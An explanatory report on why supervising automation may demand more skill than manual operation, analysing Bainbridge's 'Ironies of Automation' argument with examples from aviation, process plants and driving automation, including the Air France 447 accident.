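# Why supervising automation can demand more skill than manual operation: aircraft, process plants and cars

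## From operating a machine to supervising one

Supervisory control is the work of overseeing a process that a machine controls. Airline pilots do it when the autopilot is on, as do operators in refinery control rooms and drivers whose cars keep their own lane and distance. They give the machine a target, monitor it, and step in if something goes wrong. Most of the time this is easier than doing the job by hand, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a person who has to take over from a failing machine needs more skill than the average operator. How far this is true depends on what the person must do when the machine fails, which differs a good deal between an aircraft, a chemical plant and a car.

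Each of the three industries has its own vocabulary, so this report uses four common terms. A *manual operator* controls the aircraft, plant or car directly and continuously. A *supervisor* watches an automatic system and must correct it or take its place when it fails. In a *takeover*, control passes from the system to the supervisor, whether or not the system signals that one is needed. An *override* is a takeover that the supervisor starts because they judge the system to be wrong. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives about the simplest example possible. A lift attendant sees a passenger about to step in while the doors are closing automatically, and presses the "door open" button. This is easier than nearly all the cases below from aircraft, plants and cars, because the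 attendant can see the whole problem and the button does only one thing.

The last term, *out of the loop*, refers to the control loop, a repeating cycle of measuring, comparing with the target and correcting. A manual operator is part of that cycle, while a supervisor takes no part in moment-to-moment control and so is slower to notice and understand a failure. Bainbridge notes that manual operators in process plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over after a sudden failure doesn't have that time to prepare.

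### How the role arose

Automatic control loops spread through aviation and industry from the mid-twentieth century, and engineers wanted a rule for deciding what to automate. In 1951 a National Research Council committee, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people and machines each do best. Engineers call this the Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) prints a version in which machines do better on speed, power, consistency and handling many channels of information at once, while people do better on judgement, generalising from particular cases, and coping with variation.

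A designer using the list can go down it line by line and give each task to whichever side scores better. Bainbridge, following earlier critics, thought this was no longer enough, because it leaves out how the person and the computer will work together and how the person will stay good at the remaining tasks. Later researchers tried scales instead of two columns. One that Cummings reproduces has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, so from this level up, a supervisor who does nothing has in effect agreed.

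The name "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, which Sheridan and Hennessy trace to work by Ferrell and Sheridan in 1967. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A computer can stand between a person and a process in the same way. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes the control loop by itself, through its own sensors and actuators, while one or more people set the starting conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information. Sheridan and Hennessy say the system is too complex for one person to be aware of every event in it, just as a manager can't attend to everything the staff do.

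### An airliner

A pilot descending by hand from 30,000 feet to 10,000 reduces thrust, lowers the nose, scans the instruments for speed, attitude and altitude, corrects each small drift, and levels off at the right moment. Cummings notes that student pilots spend most of their training learning to scan the instruments and correct any difference between the aircraft's current state and the one they want.

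Three devices relieve the pilot of parts of this:

- The *flight director* works out the pitch and bank that the aircraft needs and displays them as guidance on the attitude instrument. The pilot still moves the controls to follow it.
- The *autopilot* moves the control surfaces itself, to hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent.
- The *flight management computer* holds the planned route, calculates a path and speeds for the flight, and feeds targets to the other two.

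With all three in use, the pilot does a lot of checking and little manual flying. The pilot selects 10,000 feet, checks that the displays show the right altitude and mode, and watches the aircraft level off.

Cummings writes that automation easily outperforms people at keeping an aircraft on heading, altitude and airspeed, and that military and commercial aircraft have for years landed themselves more precisely and smoothly than people land them. The pilot is therefore not there to hold altitude more accurately than the autopilot. The automation's precision depends on accelerometers, gyroscopes, satellite navigation and engine sensors, which give the computer a precise picture of the aircraft's state, and it is of little use if that picture is wrong.

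### A process plant

A process plant, such as a refinery, chemical works or power station, moves material or energy through a chain of vessels and pipes. To keep one tank at 80 degrees by hand, an operator reads the temperature, opens the steam valve a little, waits, reads again and adjusts. Waiting is the hard part, because the tank responds late and an impatient operator overshoots.

An automatic loop controls the temperature with a sensor, a controller and a motorised valve. The operator enters the desired temperature, called the *set point*, and no longer adjusts the valve. A large plant has many such loops, which the operator monitors from a control room. No one can watch that many values at once, so an alarm sounds when one leaves its permitted range.

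Plants are often only partly automated. Bainbridge describes plants in which normal running and shutdown are automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions remain manual. In the nuclear power stations that Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984, by contrast, an extreme abnormality electronically triggered the main safeguards, such as the insertion of boron rods or the injection of coolant at high pressure. The human supervisor then had to take the follow-up actions, and also managed less threatening failures from start to finish.

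### A car

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, sets out a standard scale for cars. Its six levels depend on whether the driver or the system steers, controls speed, watches the road and deals with a failure. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is the ISO version of the same document, and ISO now lists it for revision. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can have several.

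| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, if at all | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Lane and distance keeping on a motorway |
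| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request | Traffic-jam feature on a motorway |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and deals with its own failures | Rides as a passenger | Driverless taxi within one city |
| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | Rides as a passenger | A car with no limits on where it can operate |

At SAE Levels 1 and 2, the automation assists a driver, who must watch it. In SAE's example, a driver notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a curve, and brakes. The driver has to catch the error without a warning, and SAE treats this as the driver's role even when the driver is neglecting it.

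At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene, for instance because a traffic-jam feature has reached a crash scene it cannot get around. SAE distinguishes this readiness from monitoring by noting that a person can notice a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. After the request, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. SAE uses the verb "supervise" only for Levels 1 and 2, but a Level 3 user still has to take over when the system fails, and is best thought of as a supervisor who no longer has to watch continuously.

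At Level 4 the system can reach a *safe stop* without help, meaning a condition in which no quick human action is needed. SAE calls this a minimal risk condition. A driverless city car with a failing component might switch on its hazard lights, pull over to the shoulder, park and summon assistance. People can still help remotely. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car does all the driving, and it has already stopped when the assistant starts to assess the object.

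In 2026 carmakers are offering fewer systems in the middle of this scale. BMW's €6,000 Level 3 option let drivers turn to other activities on divided motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW has left it out of the revised 7 Series, citing weak demand, but development continues (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes-Benz has shelved its own system, which worked at up to 95 km/h, and offers a more capable Level 2 system instead, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). However, Mercedes-Benz is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto.

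Driverless cars have become ordinary in some places. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had reached 14 US cities by September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts their California rides that month at 1,528,823. For now, however, a private motorist who supervises a car is most likely doing so at Level 1 or 2, and must watch the road all the time.

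### What the supervisor does, and the skills it takes

Sheridan and Hennessy describe supervision as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result. When something goes wrong, it is more useful to divide the middle steps into four tasks: *watching*, *judging*, *taking control* and *recovering*.

The driver in the curve does all four tasks. Watching means seeing the gap to the car ahead shrink. Judging means deciding that the cruise control has failed to respond and isn't just about to brake a little late. Taking control means pressing the brake. Recovering means getting back to a safe distance, checking the traffic behind, and deciding whether to switch the feature on again. All of this may take only seconds on the road, but in a plant the recovery alone can take hours.

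The tasks are worth distinguishing because designers can remove them separately. An alarm takes over much of the watching. A Level 3 request to intervene also does some of the judging, since the system has already determined that it can't go on. A safe stop removes the need to take control quickly. A supervisor can also do one task well and the next badly, for example by spotting at once that the aircraft is losing height but misreading why.

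The tasks draw on three kinds of skill. The first is *hand-eye control*, which people use to steer a car, fly an aircraft, or adjust a valve so that the process settles without swinging back and forth. It corresponds to what the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen called skill-based behaviour, meaning sensory and motor routines that become automatic with training.

*Diagnosis and planning* covers Rasmussen's two higher categories, which Cummings illustrates with pilots. In rule-based behaviour, a warning light comes on and the pilot finds and follows the right procedure. This can be difficult because some warning systems use one sound for several different failures. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person has to use their understanding of the situation to work out a plan. Cummings's example is the captain of the US Airways flight that came down in the Hudson River in 2009, who had to choose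 quickly between the water and a nearby airport. Cummings ranks expertise above both categories and holds that it takes experience under uncertainty, so a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many system failures in the same time.

A supervisor also needs *knowledge of the automatic system itself*: which mode it is in, what it will do next, what its sensors cannot pick up and how to disconnect it. A manual operator with no automation to manage doesn't need this knowledge, so it adds to the job. Drivers need it because, as SAE points out, a Level 1 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the driver has to know roughly which ones. Pilots need it even when the automation is working well. After a complete engine failure, Cummings notes, the Airbus A320's flight control system trims the aircraft, computes the ideal glide speed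 and adjusts the pitch for landing. A crew that knows this can leave the glide to the computer and concentrate on where to land.

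## The argument, premise by premise

The claim that a supervisor needs more skill comes from one cautiously worded sentence in Bainbridge's paper. When an operator has to take over by hand, something is probably wrong with the process, and fixing it will take unusual actions. Bainbridge writes that "one can argue" the operator should therefore be "more rather than less skilled" and less busy than average. Bainbridge doesn't say whose average this is, but it is presumably that of operators in general. If so, this is a different claim from saying that a supervisor needs more skill than someone who runs the same plant by hand.

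The sentence comes in a passage about manual control, and the unusual actions are the only reason Bainbridge offers there. The rest of the case is scattered through the paper. It comes down to four premises:

1. The human gets the cases that the designer could not automate.
2. The human must also judge whether the machine is right.
3. The human enters late, knowing little about the current state of the process.
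4. The job takes away the practice on which skill depends.

### The reasoning behind each premise

Premise 1 starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and tries to remove them. The operator is left with whatever the designer can't work out how to automate. Bainbridge calls these *residual cases* "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Tasks that are hard to automate need not be hard for a person, and some stay manual only because the product isn't valuable enough to justify automating them. The premise therefore gives good reason to expect the residual cases to be unusual, but less reason to expect them to be difficult.

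Premise 2 is about monitoring. The person watching a machine has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, for example, the temperature should rise and fall along a planned path, so a reading that was right an hour ago can be wrong now. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an article on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, also says that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what they were looking for and would be useless if they had to take over.

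Bainbridge goes further. A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so nobody can check its decisions one by one in real time. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the human's judgement to the computer's. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. But if it is impossible, it doesn't follow that the supervisor needs more skill, since no amount of skill would help. The task is also easier than that in many cases. For example, a driver can see the gap to the car ahead closing without redoing the cruise control's arithmetic.

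Bainbridge argues that employers can't rely on a less skilled monitor who just calls in someone more experienced, because the experienced person will be out of practice too. In his review *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2018), the retired US accident investigator Barry Strauch describes a case in which calling in senior staff didn't help. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms reached the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, almost at once. For more than 17 hours the operators took them for signs of a harmless gap in the column of oil, and twice they ran the pumps to close it, which pushed more oil out through the break. The senior staff they called in agreed with the wrong diagnosis, though lack of practice may not have been what misled them.

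Premise 3 depends on what Bainbridge calls working storage, or *state knowledge*, which is a person's current picture of what the process is doing and is about to do. Operators in control keep in mind predictions and decisions they have already made about what to do next, rather than raw readings. These take time to build up, so a supervisor who has to act quickly will act on very little information.

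Premise 4 is that the finer parts of an operator's skill, how far to move a control and when, fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new value, while inexperienced ones sent it swinging back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore take over as something like a beginner and have to wait to see what each adjustment does. If the result looks odd, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was wrong.

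Diagnostic skill also declines, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

### Required skill and available skill

Premises 1 to 3 concern *required skill*, which is what the task takes when the supervisor has to step in, and premise 4 concerns *available skill*, which is what the supervisor has at that point. Either can change without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coping with an engine failure takes a skill of 60. A pilot who flies by hand every day has 70, and a pilot who mostly supervises has slipped to 50. The supervising pilot falls short by 10, although the task is no harder than before. Suppose instead that taking over late raises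 the requirement to 75, and that good training has brought the supervising pilot up to 80. The pilot now has enough skill, although the task has become harder by 15.

Someone who confuses the two can therefore overrate or underrate the argument. They overrate it if they read evidence that pilots get rusty as showing that supervising demands more skill than flying. A good safety record can lead them to underrate it, because accident statistics show only the combined effect of what the job demands and how skilled the operators are, and the record may reflect heavy spending on training to meet a requirement that really did go up.

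Available skill can also be low from the start, and automation can hide this. Strauch describes the captain of a turboprop airliner that crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. The captain had failed the flight examinations for first officer and captain once each before passing. The director of flight training at another airline said that about 2% of pilots there failed such examinations. On instrument approaches the captain usually engaged the autopilot, which steered well but didn't control speed. That worked in clear weather. On the night of the accident, in cloud and light snow, the captain concentrated on the flight path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. The case shows how a machine that does most of a job well can keep anyone from noticing that the person supervising it can't do the rest, but it isn't evidence on whether supervising demands more skill than manual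 flying.

### Three meanings of "more skilled"

The claim could mean that a supervisor needs *a higher level of the same skill*, such as steadier hands than an ordinary pilot or quicker diagnosis than an ordinary plant operator. Bainbridge's sentence appears in a passage on manual control, so this is the most natural reading, but it is also the hardest to defend.

"More skill" could mean *additional kinds of skill*. A pilot with an autopilot has to know how to fly and also what the autopilot will do next, which is more to know even if neither skill is exceptional. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a practitioner's blog post, makes the related suggestion that working with highly automated systems may call for different competencies from manual control, with more weight on decision-making and communication.

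Or it could mean that the task needs *more skill than supervisors have*. Premise 4 alone could make this true. It would hold even if supervising demanded slightly less skill than manual work, as long as supervisors' skill had dropped by more than that difference.

People who quote the claim often switch between these meanings, which matters because the remedies differ. An airline would change how it selects pilots if it believed they needed more flying skill than their predecessors, but would have them fly by hand more often if it believed they were just out of practice.

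### Manual operators face the hard cases too

Engines also fail on aircraft flown by hand, and valves stick in plants with no automation. Manual operators have always had to cope with such failures, so the failures already determine how much skill the job requires. Automating the routine work makes failures a larger share of what remains, but it doesn't make any of them worse. If the hardest case a pilot must survive is the same before and after automation, the required skill should be the same too.

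Automation may even lower it. An autopilot that still works during an emergency helps, and Bainbridge reports evidence for this from two studies. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that when the aircraft itself had an emergency, pilots reported more planning with the autopilot on, presumably because they didn't also have to fly.

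This objection defeats premise 1 taken alone, because unusual cases are as good a reason for manual operators to be skilled as for supervisors. If a supervisor needs more skill than a manual operator in the same emergency, the reason must be some difference between their situations when it starts. The possible differences are the handover, the added task of judging the machine, and automation having made the system itself harder to control.

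The most obvious difference is the handover. A manual operator may also be taken by surprise, but is already at the controls and remembers the last few corrections. Bainbridge at one point says that, paradoxically, automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control could do. Taken literally, this means that skill can't make up for taking over late. A weaker version seems more likely. Skilled people need fewer readings to work out what a process is doing, so a very good supervisor might catch up in time where an average one wouldn't. Supervision would then require a higher level of the same skill, but only for failures that leave a little time. With several minutes, an average operator may manage, and for failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response.

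Supervising automation adds the task of judging the machine. Manual operators do a little of this too, since a gauge can be wrong, but they never have to decide whether to take the controls. Strauch's example is the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The captain and the staff captain gave the automatic navigation system a setting that didn't match the sea conditions, and the ship began to wander. They raised the limit on how far it could turn, partly to silence the alarms, and left the bridge to the second mate. The turns grew. The mate, who didn't know about the settings, switched the system off, steered by hand, and made the swings even larger. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were hurt.

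Strauch considers the mate's override appropriate and thinks the accident was almost exactly what Bainbridge had predicted for an operator who takes over. Whether the accident shows a need for exceptional skill is less clear. The two captains ran back and steadied the ship without understanding the cause of the swings either, so competent steering was apparently enough. The mate lacked the knowledge of the system that would have explained the swings, and possibly also ordinary practice at the helm.

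The best evidence that automation really makes the task harder comes from cases in which it changed the problem. Bainbridge notes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by continually correcting for it, so operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. The case of a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco in 1985 closely fits this description. One of its four engines lost power at 41,000 feet, and the aircraft began to pull to one side. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit. Once the autopilot was no longer in control, the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive, and the crew recovered only shortly before it would have hit the sea.

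This case allows an unusually clear comparison with manual operation because the engine would have failed either way. Someone flying by hand would have had to correct the pull from the beginning, when it was small. According to Strauch, the investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened if the captain had promptly disengaged the autopilot and flown by hand. Because the autopilot had compensated for the pull so well for so long, the pilots instead had to recover a large airliner from a spiral, which is much harder than handling an engine failure.

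Automation can also produce emergencies that a manual operator would never face. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe a device on twin-engined propeller aircraft that feathers a failed engine's propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It was meant to keep a crew from shutting down the wrong engine in the rush after a failure. On a Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles in 1979, a broken hose triggered the device on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, which was also working, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

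Premises 2 and 3 can therefore answer the objection, but they establish a narrower claim than the usual slogan. Supervisors nearly always need additional kinds of skill. They need greater manual skill than a manual operator only in some takeovers, mainly when they step in late but still in time to recover, or when a small problem has grown under automatic control.

### Related arguments, before and after Bainbridge

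Wiener and Curry had raised several of the same worries three years earlier, mostly as questions. They asked whether people detect failures better when controlling or when monitoring, and whether there is a "warmup" delay in going from one to the other. Airline trainers had reported a loss of proficiency in copilots who moved from highly automated wide-body jets to simpler aircraft to become captains. One training manager wrote that good first officers became inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the automated Lockheed L-1011, and that the airline had doubled part of their training as a result. Wiener and Curry added that no accident report had yet cited such a loss of proficiency as a contributing factor. They also noticed that many pilots chose to switch the autopilot off regularly to stay in practice.

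In 1987 the psychologist K. D. Duncan argued that the more reliable the plant, the less chance operators get to practise intervening, and "the more difficult will be the demands of the remaining tasks" (reprinted in Macroresilience's blog essay *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation*). On this view, reliability reduces operators' skill while increasing the skill they need. Wiener and Curry thought moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous, because frequent failures keep people alert and adept, while people seldom have to intervene when equipment almost never fails. The two views are compatible if Duncan is describing how badly each takeover is likely to go and Wiener and Curry are also considering how often takeovers happen. A plant with one badly handled failure in thirty years may still be safer than one with a moderately well handled failure every month.

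James Reason probably makes the claim most bluntly in *Human Error* (1990), which Macroresilience also quotes. Reason writes that operators lose their skill in exactly the activities that justify keeping them, and that they "need to be more rather than less skilled" because something has usually gone wrong when they must take over. The phrase is Bainbridge's, but Reason drops the words "one can argue" and "than average", which makes the claim easier to remember without adding any evidence for it.

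Reason didn't think the operator's skill was the main thing to fix, either. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he reports an industry analysis of 180 events at nuclear power plants, which found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance and from decisions by managers. This doesn't contradict Bainbridge, since a supervisor may have to rescue a situation that somebody else created. But it suggests that a company might do better to spend its safety money on removing the causes. He adds that layers of automatic protection make a plant opaque to the people who control it, which is another reason for a supervisor to start with a poor picture of what is going on.

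By the time of Strauch's review, several decades of accidents had added to the evidence for Bainbridge's worries, and Strauch judged the problems unresolved. Neither the industry nor regulators had yet set a general standard for how much pilots should fly by hand. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Designers were also adding functions faster than training could cover them. On the San Francisco flight, the automatic throttle stopped controlling the speed after a pilot reduced thrust by hand, and by Strauch's account neither the crew nor the airline's instructors knew this could happen. Simulators had helped mainly with failures that crews had rehearsed, and people trained on one emergency did not reliably recognise a slightly different one.

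Strauch also reports that accidents had become rarer in aviation, refining and nuclear power. The United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year when Bainbridge wrote, but by the 2010s it had years with none. Strauch credits more reliable equipment, better procedures and oversight, and improved training. This is strong evidence that automated systems can be very safe with their existing supervisors. It doesn't establish how much skill a takeover demands, because much of the improvement may come from having fewer takeovers.

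### Deskilling, and the case for different skills

Bainbridge's claim seems to contradict a well-known thesis. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution, so that most workers need less skill and employers can pay them less. A control-room operator who watches screens all night looks like a good example of such a worker.

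Bainbridge accepts a good deal of this. She calls operators whose job has shrunk to monitoring "deskilled", and describes them holding out for high pay as the last sign of a status that the content of the job no longer justifies. Yet one page earlier she says that such operators may need more skill than average. These claims are consistent only if the content of the job means what operators do on a normal shift. Braverman was writing about the ordinary working day and Bainbridge about the rare bad one, and a job can require less skill on a normal day but more when something goes wrong. Employers see normal shifts far more often, so they may well hire and pay for the skill those shifts require. Operators seem to feel the difference, since at one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop them switching the process to manual.

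Shoshana Zuboff offered another account in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), based partly on pulp and paper mills that were moving to computer control. Workers who had judged the process by touch, smell and sound had to infer its state from data on a screen. Zuboff called this a move from action-centred skills, which rely on physical experience, to intellective skills, which rely on abstract reasoning. On this view, automation changes which skills the job needs, and whether the job ends up needing more or less skill depends largely on whether managers let operators learn from the data.

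Zuboff and Bainbridge disagree about what happens to the old skills. Zuboff describes new skills largely replacing them. In Bainbridge's view, a supervisor who may have to run the process by hand needs both, but has no daily use for the manual skills. Which description fits depends on the plant. Operators can let the old skills go only if they never have to take manual control. If they do have to, the difficulty may not appear for years, because, as Macroresilience points out, the first supervisors of an automated system learned their trade before it arrived. They are often the people keenest to automate, and they supervise well, but their successors have only worked with the automated system.

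## Are the cases left to the human harder?

The cases left to the human are usually harder on average, because the machine handles the easy ones. That part of premise 1 follows almost from arithmetic, but it implies less about safety or skill than it seems to, as an invented example shows.

### One thousand cases

Suppose 1,000 situations at a plant require action. A manual operator gets 0.1% of the 950 routine cases wrong and 20% of the 50 hard ones. That makes 0.95 failures in routine cases and 10 in hard ones, or 10.95 in all. The owners then install an automatic system that handles all the routine cases and 30 of the hard ones without error. The operator becomes a supervisor and handles the remaining 20.

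| | Manual operation | Automated, same skill | Automated, less skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the human handles | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Human failures per case | about 1.1% | 20% | 60% |
| Total failures | 10.95 | 4 | 12 |

In the middle column, the human fails about eighteen times as often per case as before, yet total failures have fallen by more than half. The supervisor is exactly as good at hard cases as the manual operator was, and the failure rate per case is higher only because the mix of cases has changed.

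The last column adds a loss of skill. If out-of-practice supervisors fail on 60% of the hard cases, the plant has 12 failures, more than under manual operation. The break-even failure rate is 10.95 divided by 20, or about 55%, so supervisors would have to become nearly three times as likely to fail on a hard case before automation did net harm. Skill decay or too little time to take over could raise their failure rate. According to *Analys av kompetensförsörjning vid ett kärnkraftverk* (2025), a study published by Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, new reactor types may leave operators with more monitoring and fewer chances to maintain their ability to handle unforeseen events.

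The example generously assumes that the machine never errs on its 980 cases and creates no new kinds of failure. An error rate of 0.1% on those cases would add about one failure and lower the break-even point to about 50%. The example also assumes that the supervisor notices all 20 cases and never interferes in the other 980, and that every failure is equally harmful.

Finally, it assumes that the 20 cases left over are no harder for a person than the 30 that the machine took. If a person would instead fail on 10% of those 30 and 35% of the 20, the manual total is still 10.95 failures, but the supervisor has 7 instead of 4. People usually mean this when they say that the human gets the hard cases. The supervisor must still have fewer failures than the manual operator, because the manual operator faced the same 20 cases and 980 others.

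Dividing the cases between people and automation can't by itself increase the number of failures. Automation increases failures only if it introduces its own, makes people worse at the cases they keep, or makes those cases harder. Bainbridge makes the last claim, writing that automation can make the difficult parts of the job more difficult by taking away the easy parts.

### Hard for the machine, hard for the person

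The main weakness of premise 1 is that a case can be hard for a machine and easy for a person. If the supervisor in the example failed on only 1% of the 20 remaining cases, there would be one failure in every five thousand cases overall, and the supervisor would not need exceptional skill.

A car that keeps its lane by following painted lines may follow the wrong set at some roadworks, where temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones. A driver who is watching can see the cones and follow the cars ahead as they move left. In a sudden bank of fog, the camera and the driver both lose sight of the lines, and the driver must decide how hard to brake without knowing how close the next car is behind. An ordinary driver who is paying attention can handle the roadworks, but the fog would test a good driver, with or without automation.

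The two cases probably differ in why the machine fails. At the roadworks it has all the information it needs but misreads it, and people are good at making sense of odd scenes. In the fog the information is missing, so a person has little to add. A person also has little to add when physics is the obstacle, such as on a road too icy for anyone to steer on. Designers can hope to remove the first kind of case with better software, so as automation improves, the remaining cases may well become harder for people too. Premise 1 could therefore become truer over time, even as the number of such cases shrinks.

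### How automation can make a case worse

Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. In a hypothetical example, a control loop keeps a tank at 80 degrees with the steam valve 40% open. Scale starts to build up on the heating coil, so the controller opens the valve by another 5 percentage points each week, and the display still reads 80. After twelve weeks the valve is fully open, and in the thirteenth the temperature begins to drop and an alarm sounds. The supervisor now has a three-month-old fault and no spare heating to compensate for it. A manual operator would have been turning the valve, and would probably have wondered by about the fourth week why the tank needed so much steam.

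The same thing happened within minutes on the Boeing 747SP in 1985, when the autopilot masked an engine failure. The problem can be partly fixed. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor the variables they control for unusual movements. In the tank, that would mean an alarm on the valve as well as on the temperature. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a gradual decline in performance is harder for the supervisor to spot. Versions of the Fitts list credit people with this "graceful degradation", but she argues that it is a drawback in a machine.

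Automation can also make it practical to run a system with little room for error. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) reports that the first nuclear power stations had large safety margins and ran at constant power. Their owners later modernised them to produce more power and to vary it, which required more automatic control. Someone who has to take over such a plant by hand presumably has less room for error than its original operators had.

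An airliner in cruise is a clearer case. If it flies too slowly, it stalls: its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. If it flies too fast, it exceeds its certified speed. In the thin air at high altitude, these limits are close together. On the Airbus A330 in cruise, the upper limit is about 10 knots above the current speed and the lowest recommended speed is about 30 knots below it. The autopilot keeps the aircraft between these speeds for hours at a time, and airline pilots get almost no practice at doing it by hand.

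### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was flying in cloud at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

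In some ways the aircraft was healthy when the automation handed it over. The engines worked, the control surfaces responded to the pilots' inputs, and the probes soon cleared. The left-hand display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. When the BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without any pilot inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to one side, but its pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and altitude changed little.

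But the autopilot disconnected at a bad moment. A gust rolled the aircraft by 8.4 degrees in the next two seconds. The automatic throttle had just been slowing the aircraft, and it left the engine fans turning at 84% of their reference speed when level flight needed about 95%. The flight control computers, which normally stop an A330 from stalling whatever the pilot does, had also switched to a backup mode without that protection. In this mode the sidestick moved the roll controls directly, while the computers still held the flight path in pitch. The pilot therefore had to keep making small roll corrections while making almost no pitch inputs.

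Instead, the pilot flying moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other pilot noticed and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The stall warning had already sounded twice, very briefly. It came on again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying responded with full thrust and more nose-up input. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute. Neither copilot mentioned the stall. The captain came back after about a minute and a half. By then recovery was doubtful, and the copilots couldn't explain what had happened.

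The crew needed all three kinds of skill that supervisors use. *Hand-eye control* required small, measured movements in thin air, and neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at that height. *Diagnosis* required recognising from the missing speeds that they needed the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In that procedure, the crew switches off the automatic systems and sets a known pitch and thrust, which keeps the aircraft level without any speed reading. Both copilots called out the missing speeds within seconds, but neither called for the procedure. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message on the cockpit displays reported this. The messages listed the consequences, and one gave a maximum speed without a minimum.

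The most demanding part was probably *knowledge of the automatic system*. The flight director's guidance disappeared from the displays when the speed readings went wrong. It came back by itself several times, and just before the long stall warning it showed a command to raise the nose slightly. The backup mode also removed a cue that warns pilots of conventional aircraft of a stall, which is that they have to pull harder and harder on the controls to hold height while losing speed. On the A330 in this mode, the computer makes that correction, as it did with the tank, so the pilot doesn't have to pull. The BEA thinks this may have helped prevent the pilot at the controls from recognising the stall.

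The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on, and it stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice, the pilot flying reacted by pulling up, which silenced it. To interpret this correctly, the crew would have had to know a detail of the warning's logic that has nothing to do with flying by hand.

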